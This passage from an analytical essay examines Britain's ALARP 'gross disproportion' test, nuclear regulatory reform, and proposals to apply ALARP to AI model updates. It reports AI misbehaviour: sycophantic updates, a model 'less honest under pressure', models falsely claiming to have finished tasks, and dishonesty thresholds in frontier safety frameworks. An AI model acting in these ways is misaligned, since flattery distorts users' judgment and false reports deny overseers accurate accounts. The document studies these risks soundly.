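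This uncertainty affects companies differently. Suppose a precaution costs £100,000 and prevents £5,000 worth of harm, a ratio of 20. A closely supervised company thinks a court would probably excuse it for leaving the precaution out, but sees a 15 percent chance of prosecution and conviction, which would cost it £1 million. The expected cost of leaving it out is £150,000, so the company pays for a precaution that the law probably does not require. A company that inspectors rarely visit might put the chance at 2 percent. Its expected cost is only £20,000, so it would save money by leaving out the same precaution even if it prevented £50,000 worth of harm, a ratio of 2. (The figures are invented.)

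The same test can therefore produce waste in one industry and neglect in another, although weak enforcement contributes to the neglect as much as vague wording does. Fingleton's examples come from the nuclear industry, which regulators watch closely. He adds that some companies new to Britain fear that challenging regulators would damage their reputation with them, so his evidence is a poor guide to how companies behave when nobody is checking.

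### The case for a broad standard

ONR describes duties like this one as "goal-based". They usually set a test of reasonableness and let the duty-holder choose how to meet it. A prescriptive duty instead specifies a definite objective, such as a dose limit, or the means of achieving it.

The main argument for a goal-based duty is that it covers hazards no rule-maker foresaw. A rule that requires a handrail on every staircase doesn't prevent falls through the café's delivery hatch, but a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable covers both the stairs and the hatch. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 had a similar gap, since none measured flattery. The UK government makes a version of this argument for the terms "intolerable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable", saying that their broad definitions provide flexibility and accommodate innovation.

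Defenders add that duty-holders have less discretion than the wording suggests. The duty-holder bears the burden of proof, so it loses when evidence is missing. Good practice settles most ordinary cases without any argument about proportion. Even Fingleton considers good practice particularly useful for companies with lower hazards, which can use it to show compliance without writing a detailed safety case (a documented argument that a site is safe). For cases that remain unclear, the principles published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero call for ways to seek clarification or a second opinion.

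These replies work well for a factory with a conveyor belt. They help less when a company has good evidence and a ratio of 6, because the burden of proof does not settle whether 6 is grossly disproportionate. They also help less with a new technology that has no established good practice, where a flexible standard should be most useful.

Companies can also lose the flexibility by treating guidance as law. Fingleton attributes this partly to a lack of the expertise needed to argue for anything else. ONR has responded with a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, which repeats that the law does not prescribe good practice. But a company without enough experts will still find it easier to copy an accepted design than to defend its own.

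### Baker v Quantum Clothing

The most serious legal challenge to the word "gross" came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Stephanie Baker began work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, and the noise damaged her hearing. The dispute concerned noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 official code of practice had set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, and regulations giving workers a right to ear protection from 85 decibels took effect only in January 1990.

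Baker relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could follow the code until the new regulations arrived. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held her employer liable from the late 1970s. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two.

The majority, Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville, held that whether a workplace was "safe" depended on the knowledge and standards of the time, which the code reflected. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr thought safety was an objective matter, so a workplace that damaged people's hearing was unsafe whatever employers believed. The employer would then have had to prove that protecting its workers was not reasonably practicable.

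The case supports the complaint about timing, since employers did not learn until 2011 whether they had done enough in 1978. But it also supports the defenders' point about good practice, because the employers who had followed an official code won.

Lord Mance called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that required an employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". The remark was a small part of his judgment, but Burges Salmon, the law firm that proposed a similar test to the taskforce, treats it as the basis for reform.

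Lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts, and Fingleton reports only that opinions differ. In English law, only the reasoning a court needs for its decision is binding. The majority had found that the workplace was safe by the standards of the time, so it did not need to decide what the employer would have had to prove if it were unsafe. Lord Mance was also interpreting an older statute in a claim for compensation, not the 1974 Act in a criminal case. These are good reasons to call the remark persuasive rather than binding. But he was interpreting the same phrase in the country's highest court, and a lower court would need a good reason to ignore him. ONR still treats gross disproportion as the usual test.

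Even if the remark is binding, it does not make the test clearer. Lord Mance rejected one account of how far cost must exceed risk without replacing it. A judge who followed him could give cost and benefit equal weight, or could still expect the cost to be well above the benefit before calling a precaution unreasonable.

### The proposal to replace gross disproportion

Fingleton's Review concluded that the case law was inconsistent. Some judges had asked whether a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, others whether it was grossly disproportionate, and Lord Mance later criticized the word "gross". The Review also called for companies to use cost-benefit analysis more. Most ALARP assessments in the nuclear industry rely on qualitative arguments, and even companies that calculate the reduction in risk seldom calculate the cost. A company that calculates both still needs to know what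 ratio to compare its answer with.

Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, set out in regulations under the 1974 Act. The regulations would list six things to consider:

- the nature of the hazard;
- how likely it is to occur;
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people;
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
- any relevant policy guidance from the minister or regulator;
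- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, or limit its extent or the way people carry it out.

The items on hazard, likelihood, harm and cost cover the risk and sacrifice that courts already weigh. The item on guidance matters more than it seems to, because it would let ministers and regulators influence the legal test without returning to Parliament, although a court would still have to consider everything else on the list. The item on desirable activities closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims. This item would let a company facing a safety prosecution argue that a precaution was not required because the public needs what the company produces.

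The Review also argues that Britain is an outlier because other countries do not use "gross disproportion". This is overstated, because Australia's rail safety law, which ONRSR enforces, does use it. That law lists factors much like the Review's, including the likelihood of the risk and the degree of harm, and ends with the cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". Parliament could therefore add a list of factors without removing the word "gross".

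Recommendation 6 deals with the three regions of risk. The government would define what is tolerable in the nuclear industry, considering society's demand for energy, decommissioning and defense. Ministers would then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce considered a full safe harbor, a fixed dose below which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but decided that a presumption would be enough.

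A presumption would answer the complaint about timing better than a list of factors would, because a company could compare its risk with a number before building anything. It would not give complete certainty, because the direction would tell regulators how to do their work but would not change the duty that a court applies.

### What the government promised

The government's response of March 13, 2026 to Recommendation 8 is ambiguous about whether the existing test will survive. In the main text, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers know what it means in practice, which implies that it will keep the test. But in the implementation plan, it promises regulations that clarify "proportionality", taking into account the changes the Review suggested, which could allow the government to replace the test.

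The response also states the existing test backward. It says employers must take a measure unless its benefit is grossly disproportionate to its cost, whereas the courts ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Taken literally, the government's version would excuse employers only from measures whose benefits far exceed their costs. This is surely a slip, but a similar slip in the regulations would be much more serious.

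The government promised to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026 to make sure its chosen option would not reduce protection for workers or the public.

The government's plan for Recommendation 6 was narrower than the Review's. An expert panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and other British industries, including medicine. It would consider whether HSE's framework adequately balances the risks and benefits of nuclear technology, whether ONR should derive numerical targets from that framework, and the proposed direction on broadly acceptable risks. But the panel could not change the framework or its numerical boundaries, and the government ruled out revising the legal dose limits or the straight-line model of radiation risk. The panel could recommend a dose target higher than 0.02 millisieverts, but it would have to justify the new target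 without changing the two figures from which ONR derived the existing one.

The panel was due to report by June 2026. ONR opened a consultation on its revised safety principles on July 27, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* still said the panel's findings would inform the principles. The consultation closed on September 18, and ONR expected to publish the final principles in December, according to Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated safety assessment principles* (2026). On September 30, Wangmo reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, which found that only 10 of the Review's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. It also found that some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late, which fits the panel's missed June deadline.

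The government also set up a separate panel, under the nuclear minister Lord Vallance, to check whether ministers, regulators and companies deliver the reforms. It first met in the summer and meets quarterly, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). The whole program is due to finish by the end of 2027, if parliamentary time allows. Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves, who launched the reforms as Prime Minister and Chancellor, had left those posts before the regulators replied with their plans, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported in September. Until new regulations take effect, employers must still use the courts' test, despite the doubt that *Baker* created about the word "gross".

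Attitudes may be changing faster than the law. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that people in the industry had begun to ask what each measure meant "in the light of the Fingleton report", and that risk aversion was already starting to fall. If this one person's impression is right, some of the excessive caution came from habit, since the legal test had not changed.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to the reforms as a whole. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government bases its case for deregulation on assumption instead of evidence, downplays safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. The last point applies well to Recommendation 8, because the government wants companies to spend less on precautions while promising that protection will not fall. It can do both only if the savings come from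 precautions that the law never required, such as the reactor's air filters. If a new definition also excuses companies from precautions that the present test requires, it will reduce protection.

### Whether a list of factors would be clearer

Laying the slabs in UKOPA's suburb would cost 3.4 times as much as the harm they would prevent. Under the present test, the operator has to decide whether that cost is grossly disproportionate. Under the Review's Recommendation 8, it would consider the danger of an explosion, its likelihood, the number of people nearby, the cost of the slabs, any official guidance, and the fact that gas could flow with or without the slabs. It would then have to decide whether laying them was proportionate, but the items on the Review's list have no set weights, so two careful inspectors could agree on every item and still reach opposite conclusions.

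The list might make decisions easier to review, because an inspector could see whether the operator had overlooked something. It could also make them harder to predict. The present test compares two quantities, even if nobody knows the exact threshold, while the list adds policy guidance and the value of the activity with no rule for combining them with the other factors.

The new test would almost certainly be less demanding, though. In ordinary English, a cost of 3.4 times the benefit might well be disproportionate without being grossly so. The operator could then leave out slabs that UKOPA's guide now requires. Fingleton seems to intend this kind of change, since his Review calls for the law to "err on the side of proportionality". The case for it is respectable, because a high factor can waste money that would save more lives elsewhere. But it is an argument for weaker protection in some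 cases, and its supporters should make it openly instead of presenting the change as a clarification.

A fixed number would reduce vagueness more, either as a disproportion factor or as a level of risk below which the duty stops. The United States is considering a simple version of the second option. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping ALARA, a related standard that requires companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the stated limits. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called ALARA "a fair idea" but said that in practice it forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, and that it was ambiguous because people disagree about what is reasonable.

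Without ALARA, a company could tell whether it had complied by checking its doses against the limits. But if its doses were already below the limits, it would have no duty to take even a precaution that cost almost nothing. The presumption in Recommendation 6 would have a milder version of this drawback, because a cheap precaution might still save lives if a very large number of people each faced a broadly acceptable risk. A regulator could treat that as a compelling reason to depart from the presumption, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

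A statutory disproportion factor would keep the duty at every level of risk. If Parliament set it at 10, the operator in the suburb would know that a ratio of 3.4 was not grossly disproportionate. It would still have to defend its estimate of 3.4, which a tenfold error in the accident frequency could change to 0.34 or 34. To make the answer predictable, regulators would also have to approve the accident data used in the calculation. They could do this for pipelines, which have decades of failure records, but not for a new technology.

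## Proposals to use ALARP for AI systems

Several authors have proposed using ALARP for AI, even though AI doesn't have decades of failure records. Their proposals cover systems that make decisions about people, models that inspect welds, self-driving cars, and models that might help cause a catastrophe. None applies the test to an update that makes a chatbot more sycophantic or less honest.

### The EU's AI Act

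The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect who gets a job, a school place or a public service. Article 9 requires their providers to manage the risks. The European Commission's April 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed changing this to "as far as technically feasible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) suggested ALARP as a "third way" if the two institutions needed a compromise.

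Their case against "as far as possible" draws on EU medical device law, which used the same phrase. An international standard treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, but the European Commission objected in 2010, three years after losing its case against Britain's "reasonably practicable" clause. Manufacturers then had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that it was unclear where to stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

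Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect the same evasion in AI, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They argue that in practice providers would stop at the "state of the art", which could mean copying the largest technology companies. Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If Google's practice set the standard, commercial pressure on Google could lower the standard for all providers.

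The authors think ALARP's bias toward safety fits Europe's preference for caution when a danger is uncertain. They add that a disproportion factor that rises with risk suits AI, which has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very serious harms. This second argument is weaker because a rare catastrophe can leave each person's yearly risk low. A factor based on individual risk would then be low too, unless the regulator gave extra weight to disasters.

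They also acknowledge a strong objection. Technologists would have to make value judgments that even courts find hard, and their employers would gain by resolving doubts in favor of lower costs. They propose that regulators and affected groups help decide what risk is acceptable, which would require new institutions.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the Parliament's words "as far as technically feasible" for reducing risks through design, instead of taking the third way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes text from the Act that also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Read literally, "technically feasible" is close to the British duty to do what is "practicable" rather than "reasonably practicable", and so leaves no room for considering cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Parliament's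 wording would work only if other parts of the article softened it.

As adopted, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. These rules would not cover most updates to a general chatbot, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

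Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example the chance that criminals using a model cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

The paper explains how other industries set two risk thresholds and apply ALARP to risks that fall between them. It presents this as one option for AI but does not specifically recommend ALARP, and says a different rule could apply in that range. It also advises companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions but not determine them, because there have been few incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why models fail, and companies have a reason to produce low risk estimates. It recommends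 that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Unreliable risk estimates are an even bigger problem for ALARP than for a fixed limit. A company has to estimate the model's risk only once to apply a fixed limit, but it has to estimate the risk with and without each precaution to calculate whether that precaution is grossly disproportionate. Frontier AI has little established good practice that a company could follow instead of making these estimates.

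Since 2024, policy has moved toward fixed limits. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the frameworks companies have since published define capability thresholds that trigger mandatory action, such as pausing deployment. It groups these thresholds with "red lines", an idea that draws on arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

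*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed system of fixed limits. A developer sets a risk tolerance, then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable safeguards. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million of damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer can't achieve the required safeguard, it must pause development.

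The authors describe the tolerance as a "budget" that developers may use up, which differs sharply from ALARP. Suppose the $500 million loss has a 0.4 percent chance of occurring each year, an expected annual loss of $2 million. A filter costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance and so prevent $1 million of expected damage a year. The developer may leave the filter out because it is already within its budget. ALARP would require the filter, and so would weighing costs and benefits equally, because the filter costs a fifth of what it saves.

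The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on limits. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Measure 4.1 asks signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. They must justify their approach and add safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail. Like a disproportion factor, a safety margin favors safety when estimates are uncertain. But a company that sets a limit of 1 percent and lowers it to 0.5 percent as a margin can stop reducing the risk at 0.5 percent, even if a cheap precaution remains. The EU's AI Act says that measures for the riskiest general-purpose models must be "proportionate to the risks", a phrase that doesn't specify how far cost must exceed benefit before a company may stop.

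Experts have not settled on ALARP's three regions. In a 2024 survey of 166 experts, participants were uncertain how many tiers of thresholds there should be (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that emerging safety practices were often out of line with established risk management, or might undermine it.

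### A worked case: inspecting welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed ALARP calculation for an AI model. The researchers, who include HSE staff, examined when a company can let a model check X-ray images of welds. They trained a model to recognize cracks, porosity and lack of penetration (metal missing from the joint). On 246 test images, it mistook 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones for sound welds, but none of the 60 that lacked penetration.

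The paper defines model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each true condition of a weld, this is the sum of each output's probability multiplied by the cost of the resulting decision. A human inspection costs £350, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. The paper's assumptions imply an average cost of about £97,500 if a weld fails because of lack of penetration, and half that if it fails because of a crack.

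The paper compares three methods. In the hybrid method, an inspector checks only the images in which the model detects a crack or lack of penetration. The paper assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but makes the comparison hardest for the model.

| True condition of weld | Human inspection | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
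| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and human inspection is cheapest for damaged ones. If the three faults are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost overall when at least about 84.5 percent of welds are sound.

The model missed none of the 60 test welds that lacked penetration, but a perfect score on such a small sample could be partly luck, so the paper's statistical method still puts the chance of a miss at about 1 in 64. At £97,500 per failure, that adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld that lacks penetration.

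The paper also gives a rule for when to stop testing. It treats the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. More testing is worth paying for only if it might change which method the company chooses. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, even perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107.

But the paper's stopping rule weighs cost and risk equally, with a disproportion factor of 1, and its definition of ALARP refers to "disproportionate" cost without the word "gross". A higher factor can change the decision. If a company has 90 sound welds and 10 cracked ones, the paper's figures put the total cost of human inspection at £45,000 and of the hybrid at about £38,400, so the hybrid is the better choice. About £21,500 of the hybrid's cost comes from failures at cracks that the model misses. Human inspection would prevent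 those failures for about £28,200 in extra inspections and repairs, or 1.3 times what the failures cost. If the failures endanger people and the factor is 2, the company has to use human inspectors. A company that already employed them would also face the presumption against relaxing a control.

### Harms of unbounded severity

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss ALARP in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about the safety case for frontier AI. Since risk combines probability and severity, even a negligible chance that a model would cause human extinction seems to make its risk infinite. They write that ALARP "ameliorates" this problem, because a developer might still release a model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

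The formula for gross disproportion doesn't support this. If severity is infinite, any precaution that lowers the probability of extinction has an infinite benefit, B. For any finite cost, C, the ratio C / B is then zero and can't exceed D. ALARP would therefore require the developer to take every such precaution, which presumably includes not releasing the model at all. It also couldn't rank the precautions, because halving the risk and reducing it by a billionth have the same infinite benefit.

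The calculation can be done if severity is enormous but finite. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, saving 8 billion people would be worth about £18,000 trillion, leaving aside future generations. A precaution would then be worth about £18 million if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion, and about £18,000 if it lowered it by 1 in a trillion. The amount the developer would be obliged to spend differs a thousandfold between these two cases, but nobody can tell them apart by testing a model.

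An upper limit on risk doesn't help much. If HSE's criterion for societal risk were scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, as its circular did for chemical sites, 8 billion deaths would be intolerable at any frequency above 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE did not design the criterion for extinction, and no developer could show that a model met it.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer explain why ordinary engineering avoids this difficulty. Bridge builders can estimate how bad a collapse could be, and it won't kill a billion people. Leading AI developers discuss scenarios as extreme as human extinction, and experts strongly disagree about them.

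A weaker version of the claim is defensible. A developer could list the available precautions and justify each one it leaves out, without assigning a number to extinction. Outsiders could then check whether it had missed a cheap and effective precaution, but the list would not show that the remaining risk was worth taking. Feakins and colleagues may mean only this, since they write "ameliorates" rather than "solves" and call for rigorous risk assessment in each context.

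### Too strict and too lax

Koopman and Widen (2024) raise a different objection in an appendix to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They compare ALARP, as a British military standard uses it, with the car industry's usual test, the absence of unreasonable risk. They conclude that ALARP might be too strict, too lax, or both for new or immature technology.

ALARP may be too strict because it requires further precautions even after the risk has become reasonable. It may also be too lax, because a company could take every practicable precaution with an immature technology and still put a dangerous vehicle on the road. A robotaxi company could face both problems with the same car if it had to keep adding cheap sensors for dry weather, where the car is already safe, but had no practicable way to fix its failures in snow.

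*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, proposes using ALARP to decide when to stop searching for situations in which a self-driving car might fail, since nobody can find them all. But it leaves the estimation of these risks to future research, so a developer can't yet tell when it has satisfied the rule.

There is no known direct reply to Koopman and Widen, but HSE's framework already addresses the charge of laxity by requiring risks to be both tolerable and ALARP. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the same approach. A company with no practicable way to fix its car would pass the ALARP test but fail the tolerability test. The objection therefore applies to ALARP used without an upper limit on risk. For AI, this answer works only if someone sets that limit. ONR makes an exception for some nuclear sites above their limit,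 but an AI developer could seldom claim it, because the developer can keep the old model running instead of releasing a new one.

Koopman and Widen's main proposal is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints rather than as reducing total risk. They imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would object to such cars despite the lives saved, and a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule them out. A similar constraint on model updates might forbid any increase in deception, but that would bring back the absolute bar, with its false alarms and its need for a margin.

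### Where sycophancy and honesty come in

Most of these proposals deal with accidents or catastrophes, but Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy as a possible cause of psychological harm, which some definitions leave out because they cover only catastrophes. In their example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it less likely to help with weapons, and the training also makes it more sycophantic. The person responsible for the risk may choose to accept the extra sycophancy.

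They don't apply ALARP to that choice. ALARP would also require the developer, before accepting the extra sycophancy, to look for ways to reduce it, such as changing the feedback, and to adopt any whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of five AI developers' 2025 safety frameworks, xAI's requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI uses this limit to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but it would be poor at catching regressions. It would allow an update that raised the rate from 10 to 49 percent and reject one that lowered it from 80 to 51 percent.

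The other four frameworks mostly set their limits by describing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". None of the limits in the comparison depends on what a further precaution would cost, which is the central question in ALARP. OpenAI's separate promise to block launches over deception doesn't mention that cost either. The frameworks also omit much about risk in general. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent.

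The closest wording to gross disproportion is in Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the "benefits substantially outweigh the risks". This favors safety, as ALARP does, but it compares a project's benefits with its risks, whereas ALARP compares the cost of a safety measure with the risk it would remove. Suppose an update brings $10 million of benefits and $1 million of harm, and a $50,000 filter would prevent $600,000 of that harm. The benefits are ten times the harm, so the update passes Google's test even without the filter. Google also promised "appropriate safety constraints", which might include the filter, but did not state how much it would spend on them. Under ALARP, Google would have to add the filter however large the update's benefits were, because the filter costs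 much less than the harm it would prevent.

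## What would count as risk and as sacrifice in a model update

ALARP's terms have no established equivalents in a model update. The table shows one possible set, with the café's cellar stairs for comparison.

| ALARP term | Café stairs | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Owner | Developer |
| People exposed | Anyone using the stairs | Users, and people affected by what users do |
| Risk | Falls | Extra harm compared with the old version |
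| Precautions | Handrail, new staircase | Retraining, a system prompt patch, a staged rollout, withholding the update |
| Sacrifice | Price of the work | Engineering, delay, lost revenue, and perhaps improvements users go without |

The developer is the natural duty-holder because it makes the model and decides when to release it. Companies that build products on the model would answer for the risks they control, such as risks from their own system prompts. HSE limits the duty in the same way. In its 2001 example, a railway operator need not consider whether a higher fare would push passengers into cars, because it does not control most of what determines their choice. By the same reasoning, a developer would have a weak case if it defended a sycophantic update by arguing that its users would otherwise move to a rival that flatters them even more.

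The people exposed to risk include third parties, such as a friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot told the user that none was due. Like a factory's neighbors, they did not choose the risk. Users chose the product, but unlike workers who know the dangers of their jobs, they may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, the vast majority of participants could not tell the more sycophantic chatbot from the less sycophantic one. One participant with a mistaken theory rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable after it disagreed.

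Retraining addresses the cause of a regression. A system prompt patch is faster, and OpenAI credits its April 2025 patch with mitigating "much of the negative impact", though it still had to roll the update back. A staged rollout, or the opt-in "alpha" test OpenAI has since planned, exposes fewer people but does not reduce the risk to those in the first stage. HSE expects a machine to have its guard even if people use it only briefly, so a short trial would not excuse a developer from adding a patch that takes little effort.

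HSE counts only the costs that a duty-holder cannot avoid. If ordinary retraining would solve the problem, the developer could not count the price of a "deluxe" version as the sacrifice.

### When the precaution is to withhold the update

ALARP weighs the sacrifice a precaution requires against the risk it removes. It normally leaves out the benefits of the activity itself, so whether a café's stairs need a handrail doesn't depend on how much people enjoy the coffee. Retraining a model fits this approach, because the sacrifice is mostly engineers' time and a delay. Withholding an update is different, because the benefits users lose become the main sacrifice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, advertised output up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's, at a lower price, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. If Anthropic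 had withheld that model, users would have gone without all of this.

Suppose V is the value of the improvements and H is the extra harm. If withholding is the only precaution left, the developer may release the update only if

V / H > D

Here D is again the disproportion factor, so for this one precaution ALARP is a cost-benefit comparison that gives extra weight to harm.

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2019) includes "the loss of defence capability" in the cost of reducing a risk, which is a British precedent for counting lost benefits. But the ministry provides defense on the public's behalf, whereas the formula in *Edwards* concerned the owner's own money, time and trouble. On a strict reading of *Edwards*, a developer could count its own lost revenue but not its users' loss, and would have to withhold more updates. That seems too narrow, because the loss to users is real. But a developer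 that counts the full value of the improvements to users should not also count its revenue, because revenue is the part of that value that users pay to the developer.

Withholding an update is usually temporary, which limits the problem. If the developer plans to fix the model and release it six weeks later, only the benefits lost in those six weeks count as a sacrifice, much as ONR lets a power station count only the extra time that safety work adds to a shutdown. The developer would also have to consider retraining and patching separately, however large the update's benefits.

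Some of the benefits lost by withholding an update may be safety benefits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, but less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Withholding it would have avoided the decline in honesty under pressure, but left users with models more likely to make such false claims.

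The decision can depend on which side of the formula these safety benefits go on. Suppose an update causes £5 million of harm, prevents £4 million of other harm, and brings £6 million of ordinary benefits. If the developer counts the £4 million as part of the sacrifice of withholding the update, the ratio of sacrifice to harm avoided is 10 / 5, or 2. If it subtracts the £4 million from the harm avoided instead, the ratio is 6 / 1, or 6. With a D of 3, the developer must withhold the update under the first method but may release it under the second. The second method is more consistent with HSE's approach, in which an analyst subtracts any new risk that a precaution creates.

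### What experiments have measured

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that sycophancy distorts people's judgment. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others talked to a non-sycophantic one.

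On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. The effects are clear for a single conversation, but they are based on what people said they would do, not on whether they later apologized.

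Effects over several weeks look smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. That difference is 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The sycophantic group also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, again by about 0.2 standard deviations. But they spent no less time with other people, and the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

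The two studies also disagree about how sycophancy affects users' view of the other person in a conflict. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. The studies may differ because Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral comparison in the imagined conflicts. Their non-sycophantic replies took the view of online commenters who had judged the user to be in the wrong, so part of the effect they found could come from being challenged rather than from being flattered. A release decision should compare the new model with the old one, which may be neither neutral nor challenging.

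Sycophancy can also mislead someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Suppose someone guesses "increases by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits that guess. Someone who takes this for independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Of the people using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its default behavior, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random examples that followed it.

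But when the researchers told the chatbot to validate users enthusiastically, 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than with the default. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise, so a developer that tested only for flattery could miss this kind of harm.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports the experiment most like an update. Each of its 1,500 participants did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they leaned, then decided with no chatbot, with an ordinary one, or with one that the researchers had made more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favored the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249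 experts surveyed, 82 percent had expected it to drive people further apart.

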